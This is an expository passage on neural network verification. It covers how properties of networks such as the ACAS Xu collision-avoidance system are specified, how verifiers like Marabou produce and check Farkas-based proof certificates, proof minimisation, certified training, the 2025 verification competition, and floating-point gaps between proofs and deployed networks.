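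| Large vertical separation, intruder behind on a similar heading, previous advice was weak left | "Clear of conflict" or weak left has the lowest score | False for the one network tried |

These formulas are precise, but the bound of 1,500 doesn't determine the advice, which depends on how the five scores compare. "Clear of conflict" could score 1,400 and still be the worst option. The property in the first row of the table rules that out, but nearly all the networks failed it. The researchers decided that this was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the property mistakenly ruled out that behaviour.

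In the second row, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and would meet in less than a second if they were at the same height. It is useful to know that the networks don't output "clear of conflict" then, but the region is a very small part of an encounter.

Harm can also come from a sequence of outputs that each look reasonable. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) describes a 159-second simulated encounter that ends in a near mid-air collision. The intruder, the faster aircraft, starts about 61,000 feet away. At second 142, the advice switches from weak left to strong right as the intruder passes directly behind the other aircraft. The angle to the intruder then jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, although the aircraft's relative position has barely changed. The paper identifies this jump as the likely cause of the near-collision,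 which none of the properties above would have excluded.

### Comparing two runs

Once someone has noticed the jump, they can easily specify that the network should give the same advice for $-\pi$ and $\pi$ when all other inputs are equal. This property compares two runs of the network, so no single run can violate it. Seshia and colleagues call such properties by their established name, *hyperproperties*. A prover can handle them by analyzing two copies of the network together, but this doubles the size of the problem.

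These properties are attractive because one can often say how two answers should be related without knowing either answer. Take *monotonicity* in the loan example. If applicant $x'$ has a higher income than applicant $x$ and they are otherwise the same, then $x'$ should do at least as well:

$$\forall x, x':\; x \preceq x' \Rightarrow f(x) \preceq f(x').$$

We can formally specify that a higher reported income must never turn a loan approval into a refusal, without knowing which applicants will repay. But a network that refuses everyone satisfies this formula, and a sensible lender would sometimes break it. For example, if someone reports earning ten million a year from a part-time job in a shop, the higher figure is a reason for suspicion.

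A simple *fairness* property has the same structure. Xie and colleagues require that two inputs that differ only in a sensitive feature, such as sex or race, get the same output. A network can meet this requirement by ignoring the field for sex, yet still rely on occupation or first name, which carry much of the same information. Other definitions of fairness apply to whole populations. Demographic parity, for example, requires the probability of approval to be the same for every value of the sensitive feature. Checking for parity can detect the use of first names, but proving it requires a probability distribution over applicants, and the consumer has to trust that this distribution describes the people who will apply.

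### Agreement with an older program

Where the network replaces an existing program $g$, one can require the two to agree up to some tolerance:

$$\forall x \in X:\; d(f(x), g(x)) \le \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the outputs. This is a complete specification, which the argument at the start of the section took to be impossible. For ACAS Xu the older program is the lookup table. The last row of the table of properties above is a weak version of the comparison, and the input that violated it was also one where the network and the lookup table disagreed. Simulations had shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to remove it by retraining.

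The two-gigabyte lookup table then becomes part of the trusted computing base, and a network certified against it will reproduce any mistakes it contains. The specification also has gaps, since the table has entries only for a finite grid of situations and the network accepts everything in between. Katz and colleagues mention early results in which the network sometimes did better than the table because it behaved more smoothly, so requiring strict agreement would rule out any improvements as well as errors.

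Agreement is also a demanding requirement for networks that haven't been trained to agree. Xie and colleagues took pairs of small networks that had learned the same task, recognising handwritten digits or traffic signs, and checked whether their outputs ever differed by more than a tolerance between 0.05 and 0.14. Every pair exceeded the tolerance on some input. Those inputs may well have been meaningless noise, because the formula covers every possible image.

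### Local robustness and the pedestrian detector

None of this helps much with a pedestrian detector. It has no sensor reading called "pedestrian", and usually no trusted older program exists. The property that researchers normally prove about such networks is *local robustness*. For a particular image $x_0$,

$$\forall x:\; \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(f(x)) = \text{label}(f(x_0)).$$

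The expression on the left is the largest change in any single pixel, so the formula means that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. This property, robustness, became important after researchers found that changes too small for a person to see can make an accurate network give a wrong answer. In Komendantskaya's view, networks cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the formula covers images that are in no data set. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) attributes the popularity of robustness to the fact that it is well defined even for images and text, where it is often impractical to specify what the network is for.

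Suppose a producer collects 10,000 street photographs with pedestrians in them and certifies local robustness around every one, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. The certificates cover only inputs within $\varepsilon$ of those photographs, so they are weaker evidence that the detector works than they may seem.

A detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every image passes all 10,000 robustness checks, since its label never changes. The producer can fix this by requiring the detector to answer "pedestrian" for every image in the region around each photograph. The people who labelled the photographs are then part of the trusted base, which is probably acceptable.

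The larger problem is that the 10,000 regions cover very little. Shifting one of the photographs sideways by a single pixel can change a pixel from 0.1 to 0.9 where a dark coat meets a bright wall, which is more than 25 times $\varepsilon$. The shifted photograph looks the same to a person, but it is outside the certified region, so the certificate guarantees nothing about it. A photograph of a new pedestrian, in different clothes and different light, is much further away.

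The producer also cannot simply choose a larger $\varepsilon$. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 differs from any other image by at most 0.5 per pixel. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the regions around a photograph of a pedestrian and a photograph of an empty street therefore both contain this grey image. The grey image would need both labels, so no detector can classify both photographs correctly and be robust around both.

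Requiring robustness around every image, instead of around selected ones, fails for a similar reason. One can fade a photograph of a pedestrian into one of an empty street in 34 steps, none of which changes any pixel by more than 0.03. If no step may change the label, the two photographs must have the same label, so only a detector that always gives the same answer can meet the requirement. This is presumably why Katz and colleagues define *global robustness* as a limit on how far the output scores may move, which allows the label to change at some step.

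The label has to change somewhere even in ACAS Xu, where the inputs have a clear meaning. Katz and colleagues tested five input points on one of the networks. At one point, changing the inputs by 0.05 could alter the advice, while at others even changes of 0.1 could not. They concluded that acceptable values of $\varepsilon$ have to be set separately for each point. *DeepSafe* (2017) looked for failures of robustness in regions found by clustering data. ACAS Xu experts who saw the results considered them border cases of little importance.

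Local robustness is a reasonable property to want if an attacker can make small changes to the pixels. It only covers stability near known images, so it does not show that a component detects pedestrians in images nobody has taken yet.

### Describing the scene instead of the pixels

Seshia and colleagues point out that a requirement on the whole car is much easier to state than one on its detector. While the car is moving, its distance from every obstacle should stay above some minimum $\Delta$. This requirement involves only positions and speeds, but it isn't obvious what the detector must do for the car to meet it. Some of the same researchers had earlier derived conditions on the network's inputs from a requirement on the car, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for failures, not as a specification of the network.

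They also suggest describing images by what is in them. Let $s$ be a list of facts about a scene, such as where the pedestrians are and how the road runs, and let $R$ be a program that renders $s$ as an image. They then define *semantic robustness* as

$$\forall s, s':\; s \approx s' \Rightarrow f(R(s)) \approx f(R(s')).$$

Moving a pedestrian slightly to the left is now a small change, even if thousands of pixels differ. One could also use $s$, $R$ and $f$ to write something close to the claim the consumer wanted, that whenever $s$ contains a pedestrian within 30 metres, $f(R(s))$ is "pedestrian".

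The drawback is that $R$ becomes part of the trusted base. The proof covers exactly the images that $R$ can produce, so if $R$ can't produce images containing wheelchairs or umbrellas, the proof doesn't cover them. Seshia and colleagues called the work on such descriptions very preliminary in 2018.

### A second network as the definition

Xie and colleagues propose to let another network do the describing. They train a network $g$ only to recognise stop signs, and call it a *specification network*. The requirement on the driving network $f$ is then

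$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

This is a formal claim like any other, because both networks are just arithmetic, and existing provers need only small changes to handle it.

In the formula, "stop sign" means whatever $g$ accepts. If $f$ and $g$ both fail to detect signs that are half covered in snow, the formula is true even though the car doesn't stop. The formula is also true for every $f$ if $g$ never accepts anything. If $g$ accepts random noise as a stop sign, the proof fails although there may be nothing wrong with $f$. To make shared mistakes less likely, Xie and colleagues advise training $g$ on different data from $f$, preferably with a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks. That seems important because choosing $g$ amounts to setting the policy, which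 is not the producer's job.

If $g$ is good enough to define stop signs, the car could run $g$ itself and brake whenever it detects one, which may sometimes be the better design. However, a specification network can be too slow for the car, and a proof would show before anyone drives the car that $f$ responds to every sign that $g$ detects.

The experiments so far are small. Xie and colleagues used traffic signs from ten classes, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, and proved for every network they tried that $f$ names the right class whenever $g$ recognises it. They suspect that the low resolution made this possible. The same property failed for handwritten digits in every case except one, in which the prover ran out of time.

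Another of their specification networks, an *autoencoder*, addresses the problem of noise. It compresses its input and then reconstructs it, usually badly for images unlike those it was trained on. Limiting a property to images that the autoencoder reconstructs well therefore removes many meaningless counterexamples. But it also exempts unusual real photographs, which a consumer may worry about most.

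### Specifications from data

If nobody can write the specification, a program might be able to extract it from examples. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) suggested using the training data as those examples.

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) derives properties from examples of the network's own behaviour. For ACAS Xu, the researchers used decision trees to find patterns of activity inside the network that go with a particular piece of advice. They then proved 3,600 statements about which inputs lead to which advice. These statements describe what the network does, including any errors, so they don't show that its advice is correct. Some were new to the researchers, who asked domain experts to confirm them. Such a description becomes a requirement when experts judge that the network should behave that way.

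In *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems*, Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues (2024) use older programs as a reference, as in the comparison with the ACAS Xu table, but don't require exact agreement. Their examples are networks that choose the quality of a video stream or the rate at which a computer sends data. In these applications it is hard to say in advance which choice is wrong, but some behaviour is plainly odd. For example, a network called Aurora sometimes kept lowering its sending rate to the minimum although the connection was excellent.

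The tool SpecTRA builds a specification from recordings of several trusted older algorithms. It groups similar situations and draws a box around each group by setting a range for every input. Within each box, the network may choose only outputs that at least one of the older algorithms chose there. For example (with invented numbers), if the algorithms always chose 300 or 750 kilobits per second when less than four seconds of video were stored and the connection was slow, the network must choose one of those two rates in that situation. Each box also contains situations that nobody recorded, where the older algorithms might have acted differently, so SpecTRA makes the boxes as small as it can while still covering a required share of the recordings.

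Chaudhary and colleagues used these specifications to find previously unknown weaknesses in well-known networks. They describe the specifications as guidance rather than strict requirements, because developers chose the networks hoping to outperform the older algorithms, and a violation might be an improvement. A consumer who accepts a certificate for such a specification has to trust the older algorithms, the recordings, and the settings SpecTRA uses to group them.

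### Specifications from language

Requirements usually start as sentences, which language models can translate into formulas. *Working Document -- Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tools for this, including nl2spec, which handles ambiguous requirements by refining the translation in several rounds. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), Wang, Farrell and colleagues combined language models with a verification tool and tested the result on nine control systems from Lockheed Martin. They report 46.5% verification accuracy, about the same as an established NASA tool, with fewer false alarms. The models sometimes misinterpreted a requirement, so people still had to check the output. Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes.

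A language model's mistake in translating an English sentence into a formula is more dangerous than a mistake in a proof, which a sound checker would catch. No checker can compare a formula with the English sentence it is supposed to express, so a faulty translation can lead to a valid proof of the wrong claim. The language model is therefore part of the trusted base unless a person who understands both the sentence and the formula reads the formula.

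Translating a requirement into a formula also works only if the formula has something to refer to. A requirement about altitude becomes a formula about the variable that holds the altitude. The detector's input has no variable for "pedestrian", so a language model translating "Brake for pedestrians" has to leave that term undefined or define it with something like Xie and colleagues' second network.

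## Machine-checkable proofs about a neural network

Once a property is written as a formula about a network's inputs and outputs, a program called a *verifier* can try to prove or disprove it. Verifiers usually look for a counterexample, which is an input in the permitted region whose output violates the property. A counterexample serves as its own certificate because the consumer can run the network on it, but if the verifier reports that none exists, the consumer has nothing to run. Verifiers are complicated programs tuned for speed, and researchers have found errors in several of them, so the report alone is weak evidence for a suspicious consumer.

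Isac, Barrett and colleagues showed in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) how a verifier can write a certificate when it finds no counterexample. As far as they knew, no earlier neural network verifier could do this.

### Two cases and a contradiction

The two-unit network that computes the absolute value of $x$ is small enough to do by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

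Let $x$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and let the claim be $y < 1.5$. The claim is true because the absolute value of $x$ is at most 1, but a verifier can use only the equations.

The method that takes the least computation is to find a range for each quantity in turn. Both $h_1$ and $h_2$ lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2. That isn't enough to prove the claim. As with the 800-byte buffer in Linux, separate ranges don't record how two quantities are related, in this case that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are never both positive.

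The next thing to try is splitting on the sign of $x$. If $x \ge 0$, then $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = 0$, and adding the equations gives $y - x = 0$. If $x \le 0$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $h_2 = -x$, and adding them gives $y + x = 0$. A counterexample would need $y \ge 1.5$, so $x$ would have to be at least 1.5 in the first case and at most $-1.5$ in the second. Both are outside the permitted range.

To turn this into something a machine can check, write every fact as an inequality with the variables on the left, and give each one a multiplier:

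| If $x \ge 0$ | If $x \le 0$ | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| $x \le 1$ | $-x \le 1$ | 1 |
| $-y \le -1.5$ | $-y \le -1.5$ | 1 |
| $y - h_1 - h_2 \le 0$ | $y - h_1 - h_2 \le 0$ | 1 |
| $h_1 - x \le 0$ | $h_1 \le 0$ | 1 |
| $h_2 \le 0$ | $h_2 + x \le 0$ | 1 |
| Sum: $0 \le -0.5$ | Sum: $0 \le -0.5$ | |

In both columns, all the variables cancel and the sum is false, so no values of $x$, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $y$ can satisfy every inequality in that column. The certificate consists of the split and the two lists of multipliers. The multipliers are all 1 because the weights are simple. If $h_1$ entered the output with weight 3, the fourth inequality would have to be multiplied by 3 for $h_1$ to cancel.

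### The Farkas lemma

A mathematical result from long before neural networks, the Farkas lemma, guarantees that this always works for linear constraints. Collect the inequalities into $Av \le b$, where $v$ is the list of variables, $A$ the table of coefficients and $b$ the list of numbers on the right. Then exactly one of these two statements is true:

1. Some $v$ satisfies all the inequalities.
2. There is a list of multipliers $\lambda$, none of them negative, with $\lambda^{\top} A = 0$ and $\lambda^{\top} b < 0$.

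The list $\lambda$ is the *Farkas certificate*. The condition $\lambda^{\top} A = 0$ says that the variables cancel, and $\lambda^{\top} b < 0$ says that a negative number remains on the right. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, gives the argument for trusting it in one line. If some $v$ satisfied $Av \le b$, then multiplying by $\lambda$ would give

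$$0 = \lambda^{\top} A v \le \lambda^{\top} b < 0,$$

which is impossible.

The other direction, that multipliers exist whenever the constraints contradict each other, is harder to prove. The consumer doesn't need this result, but it assures the producer that there is a certificate to look for.

Finding the multipliers takes the producer little extra work. Marabou, the verifier that Isac and colleagues extended, handles linear constraints with the simplex algorithm, a standard method that repeatedly adds multiples of some equations to others. When this produces an equation that no permitted values can satisfy, the multiples used to derive it are the certificate, so the verifier only has to record them.

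Marabou stores the facts slightly differently, as equations plus a lower and an upper bound for every variable, so a certificate is a list of multipliers for the equations alone. For $x \ge 0$ in the example, adding the equations gives $x + h_2 - y = 0$. The checker substitutes the bounds that make the left side largest, $x = 1$, $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 1.5$, and gets $-0.5$, so the left side can't be zero.

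### Proof trees

A larger network needs more than one split. A ReLU is *active* when its input is positive, in which case it outputs that input unchanged, and *inactive* when it outputs zero. The verifier picks a ReLU, considers both cases, and splits again wherever the linear constraints do not yet contradict each other. This produces a *proof tree* with a split at every branching point and a Farkas certificate at every end point, or *leaf*.

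Isac and colleagues give an example with two inputs, $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1. The first unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The second computes ReLU of $-2$ times the first unit's output, and its result is the output of the network. Can the output lie between 0.25 and 0.5? The tree has three leaves:

- If the first unit is inactive, $x_1 - x_2$ is at most 0. But it is at least $2 - 1 = 1$.
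- If the first unit is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, the second unit's input is $-2(x_1 - x_2)$, which is at most $-2$. But an active unit's input can't be negative.

Two units have four combinations of active and inactive states, but the first leaf covers two of those combinations. Much of the skill in writing a verifier is in closing branches early like this.

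Verifiers also save splits by tightening bounds as they go. In the absolute-value network, a verifier would split on the first unit rather than directly on the sign of $x$. The active branch gives $x \ge 0$, so the second unit's input, $-x$, is at most 0, and therefore $h_2 = 0$. Multipliers can justify the step from $x \ge 0$ to $-x \le 0$ because it is linear, but the step to $h_2 = 0$ depends on the definition of ReLU, and no combination of linear constraints yields it.

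The proof therefore records such a step as a *lemma*, which consists of the old bound with the multipliers that justify it, the new bound, and the rule that derives the new bound from the old one. The checker has a fixed list of permitted rules, which in Marabou includes eight for ReLU. Under one of them, if a unit's input is at most $a$, and $a$ is not negative, its output is also at most $a$. Another derives a bound on the input from a bound on the output, so if the output is at most 5, the input is too.

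A single run can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and most of the new bounds play no part in the final contradiction. Storing a separate justification for each linear step would waste a lot of memory, so Isac and colleagues keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. When a bound improves, the verifier combines the lists for the bounds used to derive it into a new list, which justifies the improved bound directly from the bounds in force at the last split or lemma. In the three-leaf example, the first equation implies that $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 1, and the equation for the active unit implies the same bound on the unit's output. The stored list for the output refers to both equations.

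The checker walks through the finished tree. At the root, it confirms that the constraints match those of the original question. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the two phases of a ReLU in the network, since a missing branch could contain a counterexample. It checks each lemma against the list of rules and each leaf by adding up constraints. It does not decide where to split, and it never has to divide, which avoids one source of numerical problems.

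### What happened on ACAS Xu

Isac and colleagues tested this on the 45 ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, with four properties each. Marabou returned "no counterexample" for 113 of the 180 questions. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of roughly 13,000 per proof.

The checker rejected 77 of those leaves. For 97 of the 113 questions every leaf passed, and most of the others had only a few rejected leaves, probably because of rounding. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 leaves to cvc5, the solver that also produces proofs for BCF in Linux. It confirmed in less than 20 seconds per leaf that none contained a counterexample. Marabou's answers were therefore right, even though its proofs for those leaves were wrong. If the consumer accepts cvc5's results on those leaves without checking them, cvc5 becomes part of the trusted computing base. Isac and colleagues point out that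 a solver that produces proofs could instead supply the missing part of the tree.

Producing proofs added 5.7% to Marabou's running time on average, and checking them usually took much less time than finding them. The 5.7% probably understates the slowdown, because Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods they had not yet adapted to produce proofs. A user who wants a certificate also loses whatever speed those methods would have provided.

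The proof tree also has a gap at its root, because Marabou simplifies each question before the search begins, and the 2022 version started producing the proof only after that step. If the simplification went wrong, the proof could be valid but apply to a slightly different network. To rule this out, the consumer would have to redo the simplification or do without it.

### A checker with a proof of its own

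Marabou has a built-in checker, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that it is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can have the same rounding errors as the verifier it is supposed to check.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, rewrote the proof checker in Imandra. Imandra is both a programming language and a theorem prover, so they could run the checker and prove theorems about the same code. It also calculates with exact numbers of any length, so the checker does no rounding.

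The rewritten checker stores a proof as a tree that is, by construction, either a leaf with a list of numbers or a node with two subtrees and their lemmas. At a leaf, it multiplies the constraints by Marabou's multipliers, adds them up, and tests whether the result is a negative number. To check that a bound $z \le a$ follows from the others, it adds the opposite, $z > a$, and looks for a contradiction. A sum of exactly 0 is enough in this case because one of the constraints is strict, so adding them gives $0 > 0$.

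Desmartin and colleagues proved three things about this program. First, a leaf it accepts has no solution. They call this result its core, and they needed only the easy half of the Farkas lemma to prove it. Second, the two branches of a ReLU split together cover every possibility. Third, all eight ReLU rules are correct, which Imandra proved automatically.

They did not prove that whenever the whole program accepts a tree, the original question has no counterexample, which is the guarantee a consumer would most want. The three results provide most of what that proof needs, but someone still has to show that the program combines them correctly. That step matters, since some of the 13 bugs in BCF's checker in Linux were missing checks outside the proof rules.

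The new checker is also slow. Desmartin and colleagues tried both checkers on 90 proofs about networks that steer a small robot around obstacles. The networks in that benchmark have only 32 ReLUs. Marabou's own checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof, and the one in Imandra took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Marabou needed only about 0.92 seconds to find the answers and write the proofs. Checking the proofs in Imandra therefore took far longer than producing them, whereas proof-carrying code relies on checking being faster.

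I would not read too much into the factor of 2,000, though.

Desmartin and colleagues attribute much of their checker's slowness to data structures they chose to make the proofs easy, and they expect faster ones to help. Keel, the Linux checker that was proved correct, is evidence that such a proof need not make a checker slow.

### Smaller proofs

Large proofs are also a problem for the producer, since the verifier has to hold the growing proof tree in memory. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) remove the unnecessary parts of a proof.

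Their first step is to trace dependencies. Whenever the verifier closes a leaf by contradiction, the program finds the lemmas that supplied the bounds, then the lemmas those depend on, and so on. Once the search has left a part of the tree, the program deletes every unused lemma there.

The second step removes lemmas that the contradiction doesn't need. A contradiction requires only a negative sum, and the sum is often further below zero than necessary. In the absolute-value example with $x \ge 0$, the sum was $-0.5$ using the lemma $h_2 \le 0$. With the weaker bound $h_2 \le 1$ that the lemma replaced, the sum would be $+0.5$, which is not a contradiction, so the lemma has to stay. If the claim had been $y < 2.5$, the sum would have been $-1.5$ with the lemma and $-0.5$ without it, so the lemma could be dropped. The program drops as many lemmas as it can while keeping the sum negative. One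 variant starts with the lemmas that contribute least to the sum, and another with those that depend on the most other lemmas.

The consumer need not trust any of this. If the program removed a lemma that the proof needed, the checker would reject the proof.

These are the averages for the second variant. The times are in seconds, and size means the number of leaves and lemmas:

| Networks | Units per network | Proof size | Time to verify | Time to check |
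|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 302,021 → 53,145 | 266 → 288 | 66.4 → 8.2 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 65–198 | 163,592 → 51,493 | 87 → 105 | 13.8 → 2.8 |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 → 11,550 | 1,278 → 1,406 | 1,633 → 365 |
| Wine types | 112 | 55,343 → 34,847 | 61 → 60 | 2.7 → 1.9 |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 → 8,027 | 0.55 → 0.59 | 0.32 → 0.11 |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 → 10,063 | 14.7 → 15.9 | 5.9 → 1.0 |

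Isac and colleagues summarise these results as follows: minimisation made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and shortened checking times by 30% to 88%, while verification took 7% to 20% longer, although it became slightly faster on the wine network. The row for handwritten digits seems the most telling to me, because checking the original proofs took longer than finding them, even with Marabou's fast checker. After minimisation, checking took less time than finding the proofs.

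It also lets the verifier finish more often. On ACAS Xu with 16 gigabytes of memory, the verifier originally ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 questions. With dependency tracing alone, it never ran out of memory, although it hit the five-hour time limit on 29 questions, and it completed 107 "no counterexample" proofs, up from 82. The more thorough variants completed fewer, 104 and 96.

Another way to get a smaller proof is to prove the property for a smaller network. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. One part shows that a simplified network has no counterexample. The other shows that the simplified network's possible outputs include every output the original can produce. Together they imply that the original has no counterexample either.

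Elboher and colleagues simplify a network by merging units with similar ranges and replacing them with an interval that contains their joint contribution. In the absolute-value network, merging $h_1$ and $h_2$ would leave an output anywhere between 0 and 2. This range includes $y = 1.5$, which the real network can't produce, so the method would have to undo the merge and try again. Merging may lose much less precision in a large network with many similar units. Elboher and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and leave the measurements for later, so it is unknown whether this happens often enough to make merging worthwhile.

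### Three reasons why a proof may be missing

For ordinary programs, no method can find a proof for every safe program. People might expect neural networks to be worse. In this one respect they are better. A fixed network with $n$ ReLUs has at most $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive units. For each combination, the network and a linear property amount to a list of linear constraints, and the simplex algorithm can always determine whether such a list has a solution. So a verifier that tries every combination, with exact arithmetic, will eventually get the right answer. Undecidability is no obstacle here. (The argument depends on the pieces being linear, so it doesn't carry over to smooth functions such as the sigmoid.)

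The search can take too long to finish. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about $10^{90}$ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The proofs for those networks had around 13,000 leaves on average, so the worst case is a poor guide to what happens in practice. But no known method avoids the worst case for every network. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is *NP-complete*. Nobody has a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The problem is hard roughly because ReLUs can imitate logic. If $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is 1 exactly when both are 1. A network can therefore encode a logical puzzle, and finding a counterexample means solving it.

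This affects the length of proofs as well as the time needed to find them. A counterexample is always a short certificate. As Isac and colleagues explain, a method that always produced short certificates that no counterexample exists would prove that the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, and most experts believe they are different. If the experts are right, some true statements about networks have no short proof of any kind, including Farkas certificates and proof trees.

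The third reason is that the property may be false. In Isac and colleagues' minimisation tests, 2,126 of the 2,340 questions about robot navigation (91%) had a counterexample. In the sentence benchmark, at least 599 of 1,080 did. A better verifier would only find these counterexamples sooner, so the producer has to change the property or the network.

The three obstacles need different responses, but they are easy to confuse when a verifier runs out of time. After a timeout, a proof may exist but be too long, or there may be a counterexample that the search hasn't reached.

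### Training a network to be provable

*Certified training* tries to address the second and third obstacles together. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on the training examples. Certified training draws a small box around each example and bounds the network's output over the whole box, often with the same simple ranges that gave $y \le 2$ above. It then calculates the loss for the worst output the bounds allow. For an image classifier, this output combines the lowest possible score for the right label with the highest possible scores for all the others.

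Training on this loss makes the network more robust and easier to analyse. If the correct label scores highest even in the worst case, the ranges themselves are the proof, and the verifier doesn't need to split the problem into cases. *Adversarial training* is similar but searches for bad inputs instead of computing bounds. It can also make a network robust, but the search may miss some bad inputs, so a low loss doesn't prove that the network is robust.

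The absolute-value network shows why certified training tends to reduce accuracy. Its true maximum is 1, but the simple ranges give 2 because they add the two units' separate maximums. Training on the ranges would penalise the network for an excess it never produces. Units that balance each other in this way are useful, and a network trained to avoid them can represent fewer functions. A larger input box strengthens this effect.

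It is hard to give a single current figure for how much accuracy a network loses when it is trained to be verifiably robust, but Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list two small image classifiers that give some idea. Both are vision transformers for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. One was trained adversarially with pixel changes of up to 2/255 and classifies 59.78% of unaltered images correctly. The other was trained adversarially with changes of up to 1/255, plus a small amount of certified training, and classifies 62.21% correctly. Ordinary classifiers get well over 90% on these images.

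So the networks people currently try to verify can be much less accurate than the ones they would choose to use. Certified training is not the only cause of this gap, because the designers also kept these transformers to two or three layers so that verifiers could handle them. Of the two, the one with some certified training was more accurate, presumably because it had to withstand smaller changes. Measuring the accuracy lost to certified training fairly would require training the same network with and without it, and the result would still depend on the size of the box and on the task.

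### The scale of verification in 2025

Kaulen and colleagues report on a July 2025 competition that ranked seven tools. Each tool had to answer questions from up to 25 benchmarks on rented machines of equal cost, with at most six hours per benchmark. α,β-CROWN won, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT, CORA, NNV, nnenum and SobolBox.

The networks varied enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Task | Parameters |
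|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | Stability of a flight controller | 275 |
| ACAS Xu | Collision avoidance | 13,000 |
| ViT | Image classification by a transformer | 68,000–76,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Image classification | 2.5–3.8 million |
| cGAN | Image generation | 0.5–68 million |
| VGGNet16 | Image classification | 138 million |

These are the sizes of the networks the organisers accepted, and a network's presence on the list doesn't mean that any tool settled every question about it. The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. Some of the VGGNet16 questions allow only one pixel to change, which presumably leaves most of the network's units firmly active or inactive, so a verifier has few cases to split. Others allow all 150,528 input values to change. The cGAN networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

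Verification with certificates handles much smaller networks. For their minimisation tests, Isac and colleagues used all four competition benchmarks that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. The largest network in these benchmarks, for handwritten digits, has about 575,000 parameters. VGGNet16 is about 240 times as big.

Marabou, the clear example of a well-known verifier that writes certificates, isn't among the seven ranked tools. The seven teams' descriptions of their tools don't mention certificates. Some of the tools may still be able to produce them, but the competition gives the teams no reason to try. A tool has to supply a counterexample when it reports a violation, but it doesn't have to supply any evidence when it reports that a property holds. It earns ten points for reporting that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample.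 The 150-point penalty for a wrong answer is a strong incentive to be careful, but only about errors that somebody catches. SobolBox, in seventh place, relies on sampling, and its developer describes its "no counterexample" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

The methods that make the leading tools fast are also harder to certify. α,β-CROWN bounds each unit by straight lines instead of a fixed range. In the absolute-value network, the graph of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ between $-1$ and $1$ never rises above the line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the same idea works for $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$:

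$$h_1 \le \frac{x + 1}{2}, \qquad h_2 \le \frac{1 - x}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad y = h_1 + h_2 \le 1.$$

This proves $y < 1.5$ without any split. The certificate would be a single list of multipliers if the checker had a rule for such lines and could confirm the bounds on $x$ that each line depends on. Isac and colleagues list support for this kind of reasoning as future work. Gokavarapu has designed a verifier that would combine this reasoning with splitting and record certificates for both, but has so far only outlined how to test the verifier.

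## Whether the proof describes the network that runs

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and outputs as real numbers. Desmartin and colleagues, for example, define a network as a function on real numbers. A deployed network almost always uses *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, so it rounds the result of nearly every operation. An error-free certificate can therefore describe a slightly different function from the one the deployed network computes.

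### A sum that depends on its order

The common format float32, or single precision, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to $2^{24}$, which is 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a number halfway between two representable ones, and the usual rule rounds it back down. So

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad \text{but} \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

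In real arithmetic, both sums are 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out that the first sum is also 1 in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits.

A network layer mostly computes long sums. The order of the additions depends on the software library, the processor and even the number of inputs processed at once.

Suppose a proof shows that $f(x) \ge m$ for every input in some region, and rounding can move the output by up to $\delta$. Then the deployed network $\hat f$ satisfies only

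$$\hat f(x) \ge m - \delta.$$

If the consumer needs a positive output and $m$ is smaller than $\delta$, the proof does not guarantee that the machine will return one. In the example above, it is easy to prove that the sum is at least 0.5, but the machine may return 0.

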